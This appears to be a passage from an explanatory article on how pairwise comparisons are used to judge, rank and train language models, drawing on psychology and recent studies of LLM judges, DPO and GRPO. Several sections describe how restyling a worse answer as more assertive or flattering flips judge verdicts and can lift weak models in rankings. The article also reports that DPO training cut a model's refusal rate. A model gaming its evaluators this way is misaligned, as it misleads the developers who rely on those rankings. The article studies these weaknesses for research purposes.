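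Some other recent models still use the scale badly. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions. Claude Opus 4.6 used the full range of confidence scores and had a Brier score of 0.103. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite put nearly all its confidence scores near 25% or between 80% and 100%, and had a Brier score of 0.367. Guessing at random and always stating 25% confidence would give an expected Brier score of 0.1875, and five models did worse. Comparisons might help a model like Flash-Lite more than one like Opus, but neither study tested this.

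### How people compare their confidence

Psychologists use a similar method called confidence forced choice. A person might judge whether a cloud of dots is drifting left or right, do the same for a second cloud, and then say which judgement they are more confident about. If people can judge their own confidence, the judgements they choose should be correct more often than the ones they reject, even when the dots are equally hard to read.

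Mamassian and de Gardelle (2022), in *Modeling Perceptual Confidence and the Confidence Forced-Choice Paradigm*, point out that this method doesn't require people to keep a rating scale steady. They must instead remember how confident they were about the first decision, and it is unclear whether this is easier. A language model doesn't have the same memory problem because both answers are in its prompt.

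People can compare their confidence across senses. In *Confidence as a Common Currency between Vision and Audition*, de Gardelle, Le Corre and Mamassian (2016) had people judge whether a striped pattern had rotated clockwise and whether a tone had gone up in pitch. The 20 people in the analysis compared their confidence in a visual and an auditory decision about as well as they did for two decisions of the same kind. They were roughly a tenth of a second slower at the visual and auditory tasks when switching between them. The statistical evidence that they made both kinds of confidence comparison equally well was moderate, at about four to one. This suggests that people have a common scale for confidence. A model would also need one to compare its confidence in a chemistry answer with its confidence in a legal one.

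The method can't show whether someone is too confident overall, because a person who is equally overconfident about everything makes the same choices as someone who isn't overconfident at all. This is an advantage for researchers who only want to measure how well people tell their good decisions from their bad ones, as Mamassian (2020) notes in *Confidence Forced-Choice and Other Metaperceptual Tasks*. Researchers can detect overconfidence in one task only relative to another task.

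### A top score is not a probability

The same limit applies to models. In the three-question example, Australia's score of 1 means only that it ranked first. If the model had answered "Sydney", "1543" and "Bobo-Dioulasso" and made the same choices, all three answers would be wrong and "Sydney" would still score 1. If all three answers were right, one of them would still score 0. A rule such as "give every answer that scores above 0.8" would therefore accept some answers even from a batch in which every answer was wrong.

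Researchers can easily misread these scores as probabilities. *Do Code Models Suffer from the Dunning-Kruger Effect?* (2025) examined whether weaker models overrate themselves more, as less competent people are said to do. It tested six models on questions about 37 programming languages, rescaled the tournament scores to run from 0 to 1, and subtracted accuracy from the average score to measure overconfidence. But the average Elo score is always 1000, because the winner gains what the loser loses. If the highest and lowest scores are equally far from 1000, the rescaled average is 0.5 whatever the model's accuracy. A model with 30% accuracy then seems overconfident by 20 points, and one with 70% accuracy underconfident by 20, even if neither tends to misjudge itself. The paper also found that weaker models were more overconfident when they stated their confidence directly, so its conclusion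 doesn't depend entirely on the rescaled scores.

To turn scores into probabilities, someone has to check a sample of the model's answers and record how often answers with similar scores are right. Steyvers and colleagues trained GPT-4.1-mini to state a confidence based on how often ten sampled answers agreed. They trained one version to state the level of agreement itself, and another to state the share of right answers at that level, which could be far lower. On MMLU-Pro, for example, eight matching answers out of ten might mean an accuracy of only 35%. Using the checked answers cut the calibration error on MMLU-Pro from 0.31 to 0.05, but the AUROC hardly changed, rising from 0.65 to 0.68.

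The sample has to be fairly large. If 80 of 100 checked answers with similar scores are right, the true rate could easily be anywhere from about 72% to 88%. Covering the whole range of scores with ten such groups would require 1,000 checked answers. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, also used 1,000 separate questions to calibrate models' answer probabilities, although they needed to fit only a single temperature setting.

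A tournament score of 0.8 in a batch of easy questions can mean something quite different from 0.8 in a batch of hard ones. The checked answers therefore have to be in the same tournament as the new ones, or at least be compared against some of the same answers. They should also come from similar questions, since a model that is right 80% of the time at a given score on trivia may be right much less often at that score on law.

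## Where comparison misleads: two false answers, two true answers and surface features

A judge who always picks the truer of two answers still returns a false one when both are false. Suppose a system samples eight answers to each of 100 questions, and for 30 of the questions all eight are wrong. A perfect judge returns a true answer to 70 questions and a false answer to the other 30. Comparing the same eight answers more times can't produce a true one, and it doesn't reveal that the winner is false.

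The share can be much higher than 30%. In the study by Gekhman and colleagues, even a perfect judge choosing among all of a model's samples would have picked a wrong answer for 55.7% of the questions.

Two true answers cause less trouble, since the user gets a true answer either way. But losing the comparison is not evidence that an answer is false. If the answers are "Canberra" and "Canberra, in the Australian Capital Territory", one of them has to lose, and a model trained on that result learns to prefer some feature other than truth.

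Some systems, such as the one in *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection* (2026), give the judge a "no preference" option because both answers may be equally right or equally wrong. This keeps the judge from having to pick a winner when there is none, but it doesn't distinguish two false answers from two true ones unless the judge can also mark both as false.

### The line-up without the culprit

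Witnesses at a police line-up face the same problem when the police have arrested the wrong person. Wells (1984), in *Psychology of Lineup Identifications*, argued that witnesses tend to choose whoever in the line-up looks most like the culprit, which gives them someone to choose even if the culprit isn't there.

A later experiment by Wells tested this with 200 witnesses to a staged crime. Half saw a line-up of six that included the culprit. The other half saw the same line-up with the culprit taken out and nobody put in his place. All of them knew that the culprit might be absent. Wells, Small and colleagues (1998), in *Eyewitness Identification Procedures*, report whom they chose:

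| Line-up | Culprit | Person 2 | The four others | Nobody |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Culprit present | 54% | 13% | 12% | 21% |
| Culprit removed | – | 38% | 30% | 32% |

If witnesses chose the culprit only because they recognised him, removing him should have added his 54% to the share who chose nobody (last column), raising it from 21% to 75%. It rose only to 32%, so most of the witnesses who would have identified the culprit apparently chose someone else, usually person 2.

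Warning witnesses that the culprit might be absent can help reduce false identifications. In a 1981 experiment by Malpass and Devine, which Wells and colleagues also describe, 78% of witnesses chose someone from a line-up without the culprit when they believed he was in it. That fell to 33% when the researchers gave the warning and added a "none of the above" option to the form. With the warning, 87% still identified the culprit when he was there.

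Wells also tested a way to identify witnesses who choose too readily. In the 1984 study, 192 students saw someone steal a video game. Before the real line-up, half of them saw a "blank" one, in which everyone was known to be innocent. Those who chose nobody from the blank line-up were less likely to make a false identification at the real one than those who chose someone from it or never saw it.

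These results could also occur if witnesses do more than compare faces. A witness might also have a threshold for familiarity, but set it so low that somebody else in the line-up exceeds it once the culprit is gone. If comparing causes the mistakes, the police should show faces one at a time, as Lindsay and Wells proposed in 1985. If a low threshold causes them, witnesses need to be more cautious, and taking away the comparison could even make them less accurate, because seeing all the faces together may help a witness notice shared features, such as hair colour, and ignore them.

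Later research mostly supports the second explanation. Kaesler, Dunn and colleagues (2020), in *Do sequential lineups impair underlying discriminability?*, fitted signal detection models to old and new experiments. Witnesses who saw faces one at a time needed stronger evidence before choosing anyone, but they were about as good at telling the culprit from innocent people as witnesses who saw the faces together. Wixted and Mickes (2025), in *Suspect identification accuracy from lineups, in the lab and in the field*, found that witnesses did better when they saw the faces together. In 348 real line-ups in Houston, d′, a measure of how well witnesses tell guilty from innocent faces, was an estimated 2.93 for faces shown together and 2.03 for faces shown one at a time. In an online experiment with 6,230 people, the estimates were 1.96 and 1.69. The results may differ partly because Kaesler and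 colleagues modelled line-ups that stop at the first "yes", while witnesses in Houston and in the online experiment always saw every face.

Comparing faces therefore doesn't seem to damage a witness's judgement. The danger is that the culprit is often missing from the line-up. Wixted and Mickes estimate that the suspect was innocent in 65% of the Houston line-ups.

The most familiar of six innocent faces can often pass a threshold that a single innocent face would rarely pass. In the model that Wixted and Mickes fitted to the Houston data, an innocent face has about a 10% chance of seeming familiar enough to choose. With six innocent faces, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.898⁶, or about 48%. The police can catch most of these mistakes because they know that everyone except the suspect is innocent. The witness chooses the innocent suspect in only about 8% of these line-ups. A system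 that picks the best of 16 false answers has no such protection. If each answer independently has a 10% chance of passing a threshold, at least one passes 81% of the time.

### Ranking models without knowing the answers

Pairs in which both answers are right or both are wrong might spoil a ranking based on comparisons. Remeli and Hardt tested this by ranking models by true accuracy and, separately, by how often a judge preferred their answers.

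The researchers used five standard tests: MMLU-Pro and GPQA Diamond (difficult exam questions), GSM8K (school maths), BIG-Bench Hard (mixed reasoning tasks) and SimpleQA (short factual questions). They removed the options from multiple-choice questions so models had to write their answers. Between 10 and 27 models took each test. A small open model, gpt-oss-20b, then compared between 5,000 and 115,000 pairs of answers per test without seeing the correct answers. The Bradley–Terry model turned these choices into a score for each tested model.

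The two rankings were very similar. On four of the five tests, their rank correlation was above 0.9, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. On the same four tests, the judge's ranking put 6% to 9% of all possible pairs of models in the wrong order. On MMLU-Pro, for example, this was four of the 66 pairs among 12 models.

SimpleQA was harder for the judge, which could answer only 4.9% of the questions. It still put just 20% of the model pairs in the wrong order when it compared answers, but 38% when it marked them one at a time as correct or incorrect.

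Remeli and Hardt tried four other judges on SimpleQA. The table shows the share of model pairs each judge ranked in the wrong order. A random ranking would average 50%.

| Judge | Judge's own accuracy | Wrong order, comparisons | Wrong order, single verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 59.3% | 9% | 2% |
| gemma-3-27b | 9.6% | 38% | 16% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 8.8% | 15% | 17% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 4.9% | 20% | 38% |
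| phi-4 | 4.5% | 42% | 74% |

The strongest judge by far, o3, did better with single verdicts than with comparisons. Its single verdicts were also slightly better on average over all five tests. The weak judges did better with comparisons in three cases out of four, but phi-4's comparisons were not much better than a random order.

Gemma's single verdicts show that a judge with a badly placed threshold can still rank models decently. It called 91.3% of the attempted answers correct, though most of the models were wrong more often than right. But it rejected 8% to 22% of the answers from the three least accurate models and only 1% to 2% of those from the three most accurate.

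Phi-4's single verdicts failed for a different reason. It marked most "I don't know" answers as incorrect, which unfairly lowered the scores of models that admit ignorance, because the true ranking counted only attempted questions. The researchers had left such answers out of the comparisons, so phi-4 couldn't make this mistake there. The comparisons also drew on more judgements, since each SimpleQA answer appeared in more than three comparisons on average but received only one verdict. The design of the experiment may therefore explain some of the advantage that weak judges gained from comparing.

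### Repeated text

Remeli and Hardt also ranked the models using only the answer pairs in which both answers were right or both were wrong, about 58% of the total. Just 16% of the model pairs were in the wrong order. The judge's choices must therefore have depended on something other than correctness that more accurate models tend to have.

One such feature is whether a model stops after giving its answer. Weaker models often carry on, repeating their last sentence or writing out the question and answer again, which Remeli and Hardt call echo. They found echo in 65% of all answers on BIG-Bench Hard, with rates ranging from 0% for GPT-4o to 97.8% for the tiny Qwen3-0.6B.

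To test whether echo affects the choice, they took 500 pairs without echo and added it to one answer by repeating the question and answer three times. The judge, o3, chose answer A in 65% of the original pairs, in 29% when A had the echo, and in 81% when B had it. Moving the echo from A to B therefore raised the share of pairs in which o3 chose A by 52 percentage points.

In 108 pairs where only one answer was right, the same change made only a 7-point difference, which could easily be chance. This suggests that o3 relied on truth when only one answer was true, and otherwise on tidiness. But with so few pairs, the real effect could be as large as 21 points. It may also be larger for a judge that knows less than o3, because a judge that can't tell which answer is true is in much the same position as one comparing two false answers.

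Other features of style mattered less to the rankings. The rankings hardly changed when Remeli and Hardt adjusted the scores for length, headings, bold text and lists, and for the judge's preference for models from its own family.

An accurate ranking of models doesn't show whether any of them is good enough to use. Three models that are right 5%, 10% and 15% of the time could get the same order and similar scores as three that are right 75%, 80% and 85% of the time. Remeli and Hardt acknowledge that their method "does not detect collective incompetence". They also didn't test what happens when a developer deliberately trains a model to win comparisons.

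### Making a worse answer sound better

People can try to win comparisons by changing how an answer sounds. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) tested how judges respond when an answer is made more assertive, more flattering, or both wordier and more complex. The judges were four open models from the Llama and Qwen families, with 3 to 72 billion parameters. For comparisons, the judge saw each pair in both orders and could choose either answer or a tie. For single scores, it rated each answer from 1 to 7, and the researchers averaged the possible ratings, weighted by their probabilities.

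In one experiment, the judges rated only how well an answer followed formatting instructions, such as "reply in exactly 3 paragraphs", which a computer can check. Both answers in each pair followed every instruction, but one had been rewritten in a different style, so the right verdict was a tie. When the judges scored each answer separately, the scores tied in 85% to 93% of the pairs. When they compared the two answers directly, they called a tie in only 2% to 7%, even though the prompt allowed ties.

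A judge who gives every answer the same score would also produce many ties, so ties alone don't show good judgement. Tripathi and colleagues therefore also used pairs in which one answer broke one, two or three instructions. Comparing the answers and scoring them separately both usually identified the better one, especially when the other broke several instructions. When the researchers made the worse answer more assertive, comparisons became much less accurate, mainly for answers that broke only one or two instructions, while the accuracy of single scores barely changed.

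Ties are a problem when the answers really do differ. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, a judge that scored answers individually gave tied scores in 67% of pairs, and comparing the answers directly revealed differences that the scores had missed. Direct comparison helps when one answer is true and the other false because the judge readily picks a winner, but this same readiness misleads when both answers are equally good.

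The other main experiment used MT-Bench, a set of 80 open-ended questions with answers from six models. Tripathi and colleagues recorded which of two answers a judge preferred, had another model rewrite the losing answer, and asked the judge again. They told this model to change only the tone and keep any factual errors. The table shows how often the rewritten answer won, averaged over the four judges.

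| Change to the losing answer | Single scores | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| More assertive | 9.0% | 35.5% |
| Wordier and more complex | 9.3% | 35.2% |
| More flattering | 9.7% | 34.9% |

Comparisons were almost four times as likely to flip. All four judges flipped in 32% to 38% of comparisons, and the larger ones were no more resistant than the small ones.

These changed judgements can't be counted as errors, because nobody had established which answer was better. Three very different rewrites also had almost the same effect, which is odd. Part of that effect may come simply from having a capable model rewrite the answer, and a rewrite in a neutral tone would show how much. The comparison between the two methods is more informative than the 35% itself, because both were tested on the same rewritten answers.

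Finally, Tripathi and colleagues made the answers of the three lowest-ranked models more assertive and ranked all six models again. The three models rose sharply in the ranking based on comparisons, though the content of their answers was no better. The ranking based on single scores changed less.

### Comparing after judging each answer alone

Jeong, Park and colleagues (2025), in *The Comparative Trap*, also found that comparing makes judges more easily swayed by superficial qualities such as length and an authoritative tone, but only for some kinds of answers. They used 1,131 human judgements of ordinary answers from MT-Bench and 319 pairs of answers from LLMBar-Adversarial. In each LLMBar pair, one answer follows the instruction and the other looks better but doesn't. One instruction, for example, asks for *an* example of artificial intelligence. One answer describes a robot vacuum cleaner,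 and the other lists nine uses of AI in medicine, finance and elsewhere. GPT-3.5 preferred the list for its breadth.

The table shows how often each judge agreed with the human choice. PREPAIR is the researchers' own method.

| Judge | LLMBar: single scores | LLMBar: comparisons | LLMBar: PREPAIR | MT-Bench: single scores | MT-Bench: comparisons | MT-Bench: PREPAIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
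| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 52.4% | 36.1% | 54.2% | 51.6% | 60.7% | 61.4% |
| GPT-4o mini | 78.1% | 68.0% | 78.1% | 61.7% | 67.2% | 64.1% |
| GPT-4 | 82.8% | 77.7% | 80.9% | 54.6% | 67.9% | 65.3% |
| GPT-4o | 87.8% | 85.9% | 86.2% | 52.3% | 69.4% | 69.5% |

On the misleading pairs, single scores were more accurate than comparisons for every judge. GPT-3.5's comparisons were right only 36% of the time, well below the 50% expected from guessing, so it tended to choose the attractive wrong answer. The gap between the methods was 16 points for GPT-3.5 but only 2 points for GPT-4o, so stronger judges seem harder to fool, at least with these pairs.

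On ordinary pairs, these four judges did better comparing answers than scoring them singly, though a fifth, Llama 3.1 8B, did 12.6 points worse. Coarse scoring could explain some of the four judges' improvement, because the single scores for MT-Bench were whole numbers. But Jeong and colleagues also tried probability-weighted scores on 358 other pairs of chat answers, and comparing still gave better results, by 12 points for GPT-3.5 and 4 points for GPT-4o. This is some of the clearest evidence that seeing two answers together can help even when single scores have a fine scale, although the judges were assessing quality, not truth.

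Jeong and colleagues had a judge write out the strengths and weaknesses of both answers in misleading pairs before choosing one. The researchers then read 100 explanations that had led to a wrong choice. In 64 of them, the judge had correctly described what was wrong with the answer it went on to choose, but had given the flaw too little weight.

PREPAIR tries to prevent this by keeping the answers apart at first. Suppose the question asks for the derivative of 2x² + 5x, and the answers are a friendly sentence ending in "2x + 5" and a bare "4x + 5". The method has three steps:

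1. The judge sees only the friendly answer and writes a short assessment, which should point out that the derivative is wrong.
2. It sees only the bare answer and writes an assessment of that.
3. It sees both answers with both assessments, and chooses.

PREPAIR raised the average accuracy of comparisons on the misleading pairs from 59.5% to 70.6% across six judges. To test whether separate assessment mattered, the researchers also had judges write the same kind of assessments while looking at both answers. GPT-3.5 reached 37.6% this way, compared with 54.2% when it assessed the answers separately. Seeing both answers made no difference for GPT-4o.

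PREPAIR only partly solves the problem. On the misleading pairs, GPT-4 and GPT-4o still did slightly better with plain single scores than with PREPAIR. On the ordinary pairs, GPT-4 and GPT-4o mini scored two to three points lower with PREPAIR than with direct comparison. PREPAIR also needs an extra model call to assess each answer, though a tournament can reuse these assessments in later rounds.

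People can show the opposite pattern. In *Peering Through Preferences*, human annotators gave higher ratings to denser answers when they scored answers one at a time, but preferred the more accurate answer when they compared two. So comparison doesn't always favour style over substance, and a judge's errors probably have to be measured for each judge and task.

### Good rankings from unreliable verdicts

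Remeli and Hardt's rankings were mostly accurate, while Tripathi and colleagues could overturn a third of the verdicts by changing the tone. Both results can be right, because a ranking averages thousands of verdicts. Suppose one model answers 60% of questions correctly and another 50%, independently of each other. The judge picks the true answer in 70% of mixed pairs and tosses a coin in the rest. For every 100 questions, we can expect:

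| Pair | Number | Wins for the stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| Only the stronger model is right | 30 | 21 |
| Only the weaker model is right | 20 | 6 |
| Both right | 30 | 15 |
| Both wrong | 20 | 10 |
| Total | 100 | 52 |

The stronger model wins only 52% of individual comparisons, but it comes out ahead in about 90% of contests with 1,000 comparisons and in almost all contests with 10,000. However, 35 of every 100 winning answers are false. In 15 of those cases the judge chose a false answer over a true one, and in the other 20 both answers were false. A developer can use these comparisons to choose the better model, but a user who reads one winning answer has no good reason to trust it.

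A judge can also give different verdicts on the same pair of answers. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, had two small OpenAI models compare 29 pairs of answers 50 times each. On average, 13.6% of a judge's verdicts on a pair differed from its majority verdict on that pair. The judges kept picking winners even though, when they scored each answer separately, the average scores for the two typically differed by less than 0.4 points out of 10. The pairs were deliberately close, so verdicts on more unequal answers should be steadier. It took 11 repeats for the majority verdict to match the 50-run majority 95% of the time.

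Averaging removes random errors like these, but not a preference that favours one model. In the example, suppose the weaker model learns to sound more assertive, and the judge picks it in 60% of the pairs where both answers are right or both are wrong. The stronger model's wins in those 50 pairs fall from 25 to 20, so its total falls from 52 to 47. The weaker model now ranks first, and collecting more comparisons makes the wrong order look more certain.

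Remeli and Hardt's models had no incentive to win by being assertive, and echo, the feature that influenced the judge most, was more common in weaker models. Style therefore mostly pushed the ranking in the right direction. Tripathi and colleagues deliberately gave the attractive style to the weakest models, which pushed the ranking in the wrong direction. In the example, the judge needs to favour the weaker model in only 54% of the pairs where both answers are true or both are false to cancel out a ten-point lead in accuracy.

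## What training on pairs teaches about truth, and what it leaves out

Developers use comparisons to train models as well as to choose between answers. With enough pairs that each contain one true and one false answer, a model can learn to score true answers above false ones to the same question. But the usual training method doesn't teach the model which score to use as the threshold between true and false, and it can even produce scores for which no good threshold exists.

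### From a label to a trained model

Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, describes the usual method, which has three steps:

1. A person or a model compares two answers to the same question and picks one. For example, Canberra beats Sydney.
2. Developers train a reward model to score winners above losers. The loss for a pair is minus the natural logarithm of the winner's chance of winning under the Bradley–Terry formula. With scores of 2 for Canberra and 1 for Sydney, that chance is 0.73 and the loss is 0.31. Training makes the average loss over all pairs as small as possible.
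3. Developers train the language model itself, which researchers call the policy, to write answers that score highly. A penalty keeps the policy close to a reference model, usually the model it started as, because the reward model's scores are less reliable for unfamiliar kinds of answers.

### Adding a constant to every score

Suppose we add the same number, c, to the scores of both answers in the second step:

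(score of Canberra + c) − (score of Sydney + c) = score of Canberra − score of Sydney

If we add a constant c to the score of every answer to a question, c cancels when we compare two of those answers, so the probability and the loss stay the same. We could add 3 to every score for one question and subtract 50 from every score for another, and the reward model would fit the labels as well as before. Collecting more pairs doesn't help us determine c, because it cancels in every pair of answers to the same question.

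For example, a reward model might give these scores to the answers to two questions:

| | Winner | Loser | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question 1 | 2 (true) | 1 (false) | 0.31 |
| Question 2 | 4 (false) | 3 (false) | 0.31 |

Any threshold low enough to accept the true answer also accepts both false answers to question 2. Subtracting 3 from the scores for question 2 makes them 1 and 0, and a threshold of 1.5 then makes no mistakes. Both sets of scores have the same loss, so the labels give no reason to prefer one to the other.

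In a real reward model, a single network scores the answers to every question, so these constants aren't random. If the network learns some general sign of truth, its scores may be roughly comparable across questions. But the scores may also depend on the question's topic or difficulty. The loss can't correct this directly, because both answers in a pair belong to the same question.

The labels also can't show whether the answers in a pair are both true or both false. If the judge picks at random in both cases, each answer wins half the time, and the best-fitting scores are equal within each pair.

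### When the missing constant matters

The constant makes no difference to a system that samples several answers to one question and keeps the highest-scoring one. Less obviously, it makes no difference to the policy either. Zhao shows that the ideal policy gives each answer a probability proportional to

reference model's probability × exp(score / β)

where β sets the strength of the penalty. Adding c to every score multiplies all these weights by exp(c/β), which cancels when we rescale them to add up to 1. If the reference model finds the two answers to question 1 equally likely and β is 1, the ideal policy gives the true answer 73% of the time. For question 2, it gives the higher-scoring false answer 73% of the time. The policy has learned to prefer one false answer to another, whatever the constant.

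The constant does matter when someone compares scores for different questions. A developer who keeps only answers scoring above 2.5 as new training data would keep both false answers in the example and discard the true one. A system that sends its lowest-scoring answers to a person for checking would send the answers to question 1 first. A system that abstains when scores fall below 2.5 would withhold the true answer and give a false one to question 2. Training can teach a model when to abstain only if "I don't know" is one of the answers in the pairs, or if the rewards assign a value to abstaining.

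### Training without a reward model

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method from 2023, skips the reward model and trains the policy on the pairs directly. To derive it, we can rearrange the formula for the ideal policy to get the score:

score = β × log(policy's probability / reference model's probability) + constant

The constant comes from rescaling the weights and is the same for every answer to a question, so it cancels when we subtract the loser's score from the winner's. We can then put the difference straight into the Bradley–Terry loss. This cancellation lets DPO do without a reward model, and it is also why a reward model has no threshold.

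The DPO loss depends on how much the winner's probability has grown relative to the loser's. The table shows a policy before training and two possible results, with β set to 1.

| | Canberra | Sydney | All other answers | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.69 |
| Result A | 0.80 | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Result B | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.78 | 0.10 |

Canberra is ten times as likely as Sydney in both results, so the loss is the same. But in result B the policy gives the right answer half as often as before, and most of the probability has gone to answers outside the pair, such as Melbourne. Canberra's probability can't exceed 1, so it can grow by a factor of at most 2.5, while Sydney's can shrink by any factor. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) notes that the losing answer can dominate training for a similar reason.

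### Can both answers become less likely?

This happens in practice. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call it likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*, and they produced it with a single question and one-word answers. They trained a small model, OLMo-1B, to prefer "No" to "Never" when asked whether it agreed with a statement. Averaged over ten runs, the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to a low of 0.01, and much of the lost probability went to "Yes".

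The displacement is sometimes harmless. When the same researchers trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but variants such as lowercase "yes" gained the most. But when they trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse dangerous requests, the share it refused fell from 74.4% to 33.4%.

Razin and colleagues trace the problem to pairs of answers that the model represents similarly, because lowering the loser's probability then tends to lower the winner's too. Removing the most similar pairs prevented the fall in refusals. This could complicate training on truth, because two paragraphs that differ only in the date of Marie Curie's Nobel Prize are easy to compare but may be among the riskiest pairs to use in DPO.

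Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, tracked individual answers over four passes through a set of summaries of Reddit posts. Of the winning summaries whose probability fell during the first pass, 99.63% kept falling in every later one. They explain that the DPO loss also fits a problem in which the penalty for moving away from the reference model covers only the answers in the training pairs. If some answer outside the pairs has at least as high a reward, the ideal solution to that problem cuts the probability of each answer in a pair to at most 37% of its original value.

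They also designed another loss, SquaredPO, which penalises such falls more strongly. Winning summaries still became less likely, but the drop was smaller, and only 4.21% of those that fell at first kept falling. SquaredPO's benefit in GPT-4's comparisons appeared only with longer training. After one pass, GPT-4 preferred the DPO model's summaries to the original model's in 51.8% of cases, compared with 50.8% for SquaredPO. After four passes, the figures were 34.7% for DPO and 51.0% for SquaredPO.

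Another remedy is to add ordinary training on the winning answers. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) reports hardly any decline with this added training, but didn't test whether a decline would have occurred without it. Razin and colleagues found that removing similar pairs protected refusals better than adding this kind of training did.

*Differential Information Distribution* (2025) argues that a fall in the winner's probability can be part of learning a complex preference rather than a defect, because the policy spreads its probability over a wider range of responses. This makes more sense for a request like "write a poem about autumn", which has countless good answers, than for a question like "what is the capital of Australia?", which has one. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) cites four earlier papers that found DPO tends to harm maths and reasoning, where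 only a few answers are correct and most of the other responses that could gain probability are wrong.

### How right-or-wrong labels become relative

Labelling every answer as right or wrong may not avoid these problems, because a popular training method turns such labels back into comparisons. In group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the model writes several answers to a question, and a program gives each right answer a reward of 1 and each wrong one 0. GRPO then subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward. Training makes an answer more likely if the result is positive and less likely if it is negative.

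Suppose 2 of 8 answers are right, and the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The average is 0.25, and subtracting it gives each right answer +0.75 and each wrong one −0.25. If 7 of 8 are right, a right answer gets only +0.125. If all or none are right, every answer gets 0, because each reward equals the average. Adding a constant to all the rewards for a question changes nothing here either, because the average shifts by the same amount.

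A group of answers that are all wrong does less harm here than a pair of wrong answers in preference training. A preference label on the pair makes one of the wrong answers more likely, while the group teaches the policy nothing, so the policy doesn't learn that all its answers were wrong.

Groups with no right answer are common. If each answer has a 25% chance of being right, about 10% of groups of eight have no right answer. With a 1% chance, about 92% have none. *Don't Waste Mistakes* (2025) used groups of 16. Nearly 45% of them had no right answer early in training, and about 35% had none by the end.

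Nie, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO*, replaced the group average with a fixed reference, so that every right answer gets +1 and every wrong one −1. They trained Qwen3.5-9B on school maths problems. In one run with groups of four, 55% of the groups were entirely wrong and 14% entirely right, so under the usual method the model learned nothing from more than two-thirds of them. The model's accuracy was 25.5% before training, and the table shows its accuracy afterwards.

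| Group size | Group average | Fixed reference |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 28.4% | 73.8% |
| 8 | 81.7% | 85.8% |

The fixed reference made a very large difference with groups of four answers but a difference of only about four points with groups of eight, because larger groups more often contain both right and wrong answers. Developers can therefore solve much of the problem by sampling more answers for each question, if the model sometimes gets the question right.

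*NGRPO* (2025) keeps the group average but adds an imaginary perfect answer to every group. With eight wrong answers, the average score rises from 0 to 1/9, so each wrong answer is about 0.11 below average and becomes less likely.

Partial credit creates a different problem, because a wrong answer can score above the average. Suppose negative rewards mean "wrong" and four answers get −2, −2, −2 and −1. The average is −1.75, so the answer with −1 gets +0.75, the same as a right answer got when 2 of 8 were right. Garg, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *CoRPO*, prevent this by replacing the average with a minimum score for a correct answer whenever the average is lower. With a minimum of 0, the four answers get −2, −2, −2 and −1, so training makes all of them less likely. Once the average rises above the minimum, the method works like ordinary GRPO and scores correct answers relative to each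 other. Models trained on code with CoRPO did better on maths than models trained on code with GRPO, and models trained on maths with CoRPO did better on code than their GRPO counterparts.

### Training on wrong answers only

Reinforcing a wrong answer can still be useful if it is less wrong than the alternative. Yao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Varying Shades of Wrong*, tested this by removing all the right answers from their training data. They used four tasks and measured how wrong an answer was in a different way for each:

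- In a puzzle with three blanks to fill, they counted the correct blanks.
- For the shortest route through a network, they measured the length. If the shortest route has length 5, an answer of 8 is less wrong than 11.
- For biographies, they measured the share of facts that Wikipedia passages supported.
- For common-sense questions, they used another model's plausibility scores.

The researchers used these measures mainly to check the results. GPT-4o judged most of the training pairs without seeing the right answers. When it compared two wrong answers, it picked the less wrong one 56.2% of the time. This rose to 62.4% when the researchers kept only verdicts that stayed the same when they swapped the order of the answers. When GPT-4o scored the answers instead, and the researchers kept only the tenth of pairs with the largest score gaps, accuracy was 70.9%. Scoring did better partly because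 this filter removed ties and close calls, so the figures don't show that GPT-4o is better at scoring answers than comparing them.

Yao and colleagues then trained Llama-3-8B with DPO on 4,000 pairs at a time. The table shows the results for pairs of the model's own wrong answers, labelled either by comparing the two answers (with the check for order) or by scoring them (using the pairs with the largest gaps in score).

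| Task | Accuracy: before | Comparing | Scoring | Calibration error: before | Comparing | Scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzle | 55.5% | 62.7% | 58.4% | 0.235 | 0.096 | 0.315 |
| Shortest route | 14.2% | 17.9% | 29.2% | 0.649 | 0.493 | 0.578 |
| Biographies | 2.7% | 5.9% | 7.5% | 0.576 | 0.500 | 0.561 |
| Common sense | 66.9% | 69.0% | 68.1% | 0.053 | 0.049 | 0.020 |

The study tested eight sets of training pairs on each of the four tasks, for 32 results in total. The remaining wrong answers became less wrong in all 32, and accuracy rose in 30. Calibration improved in 23 and got worse in nine. On average, accuracy rose by 4.5 percentage points and calibration error fell by 0.044.

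A model's calibration error can fall even when the model becomes more confident. If the model was overconfident throughout on the shortest-route task, its average confidence equals its accuracy plus its calibration error. This gives 79% before training, 67% after training on comparisons, and 87% after training on scores. Training on scores therefore made the model more confident, and its calibration improved only because its accuracy rose by even more.

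A model trained only on wrong answers can still end up giving more right ones. Yao and colleagues suggest that moving towards less wrong answers sometimes leads the model to a right one. Many of their wrong answers are also partly true. A puzzle with two correct blanks is closer to the truth than a puzzle with one, so the pair resembles a mixed pair. Likelihood displacement might also help, since DPO can move probability away from both wrong answers and some of it may go to the right one. The study doesn't separate these explanations. It did find almost no correlation between the gain in accuracy and the accuracy of the labels, so some of the gain may come from the training itself rather than from the information in the labels.

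The method is less promising when no wrong answer is closer to the truth than another. Sydney and Melbourne are equally wrong as answers to what the capital of Australia is, so a model that learns to prefer Sydney has learned nothing about the right answer.

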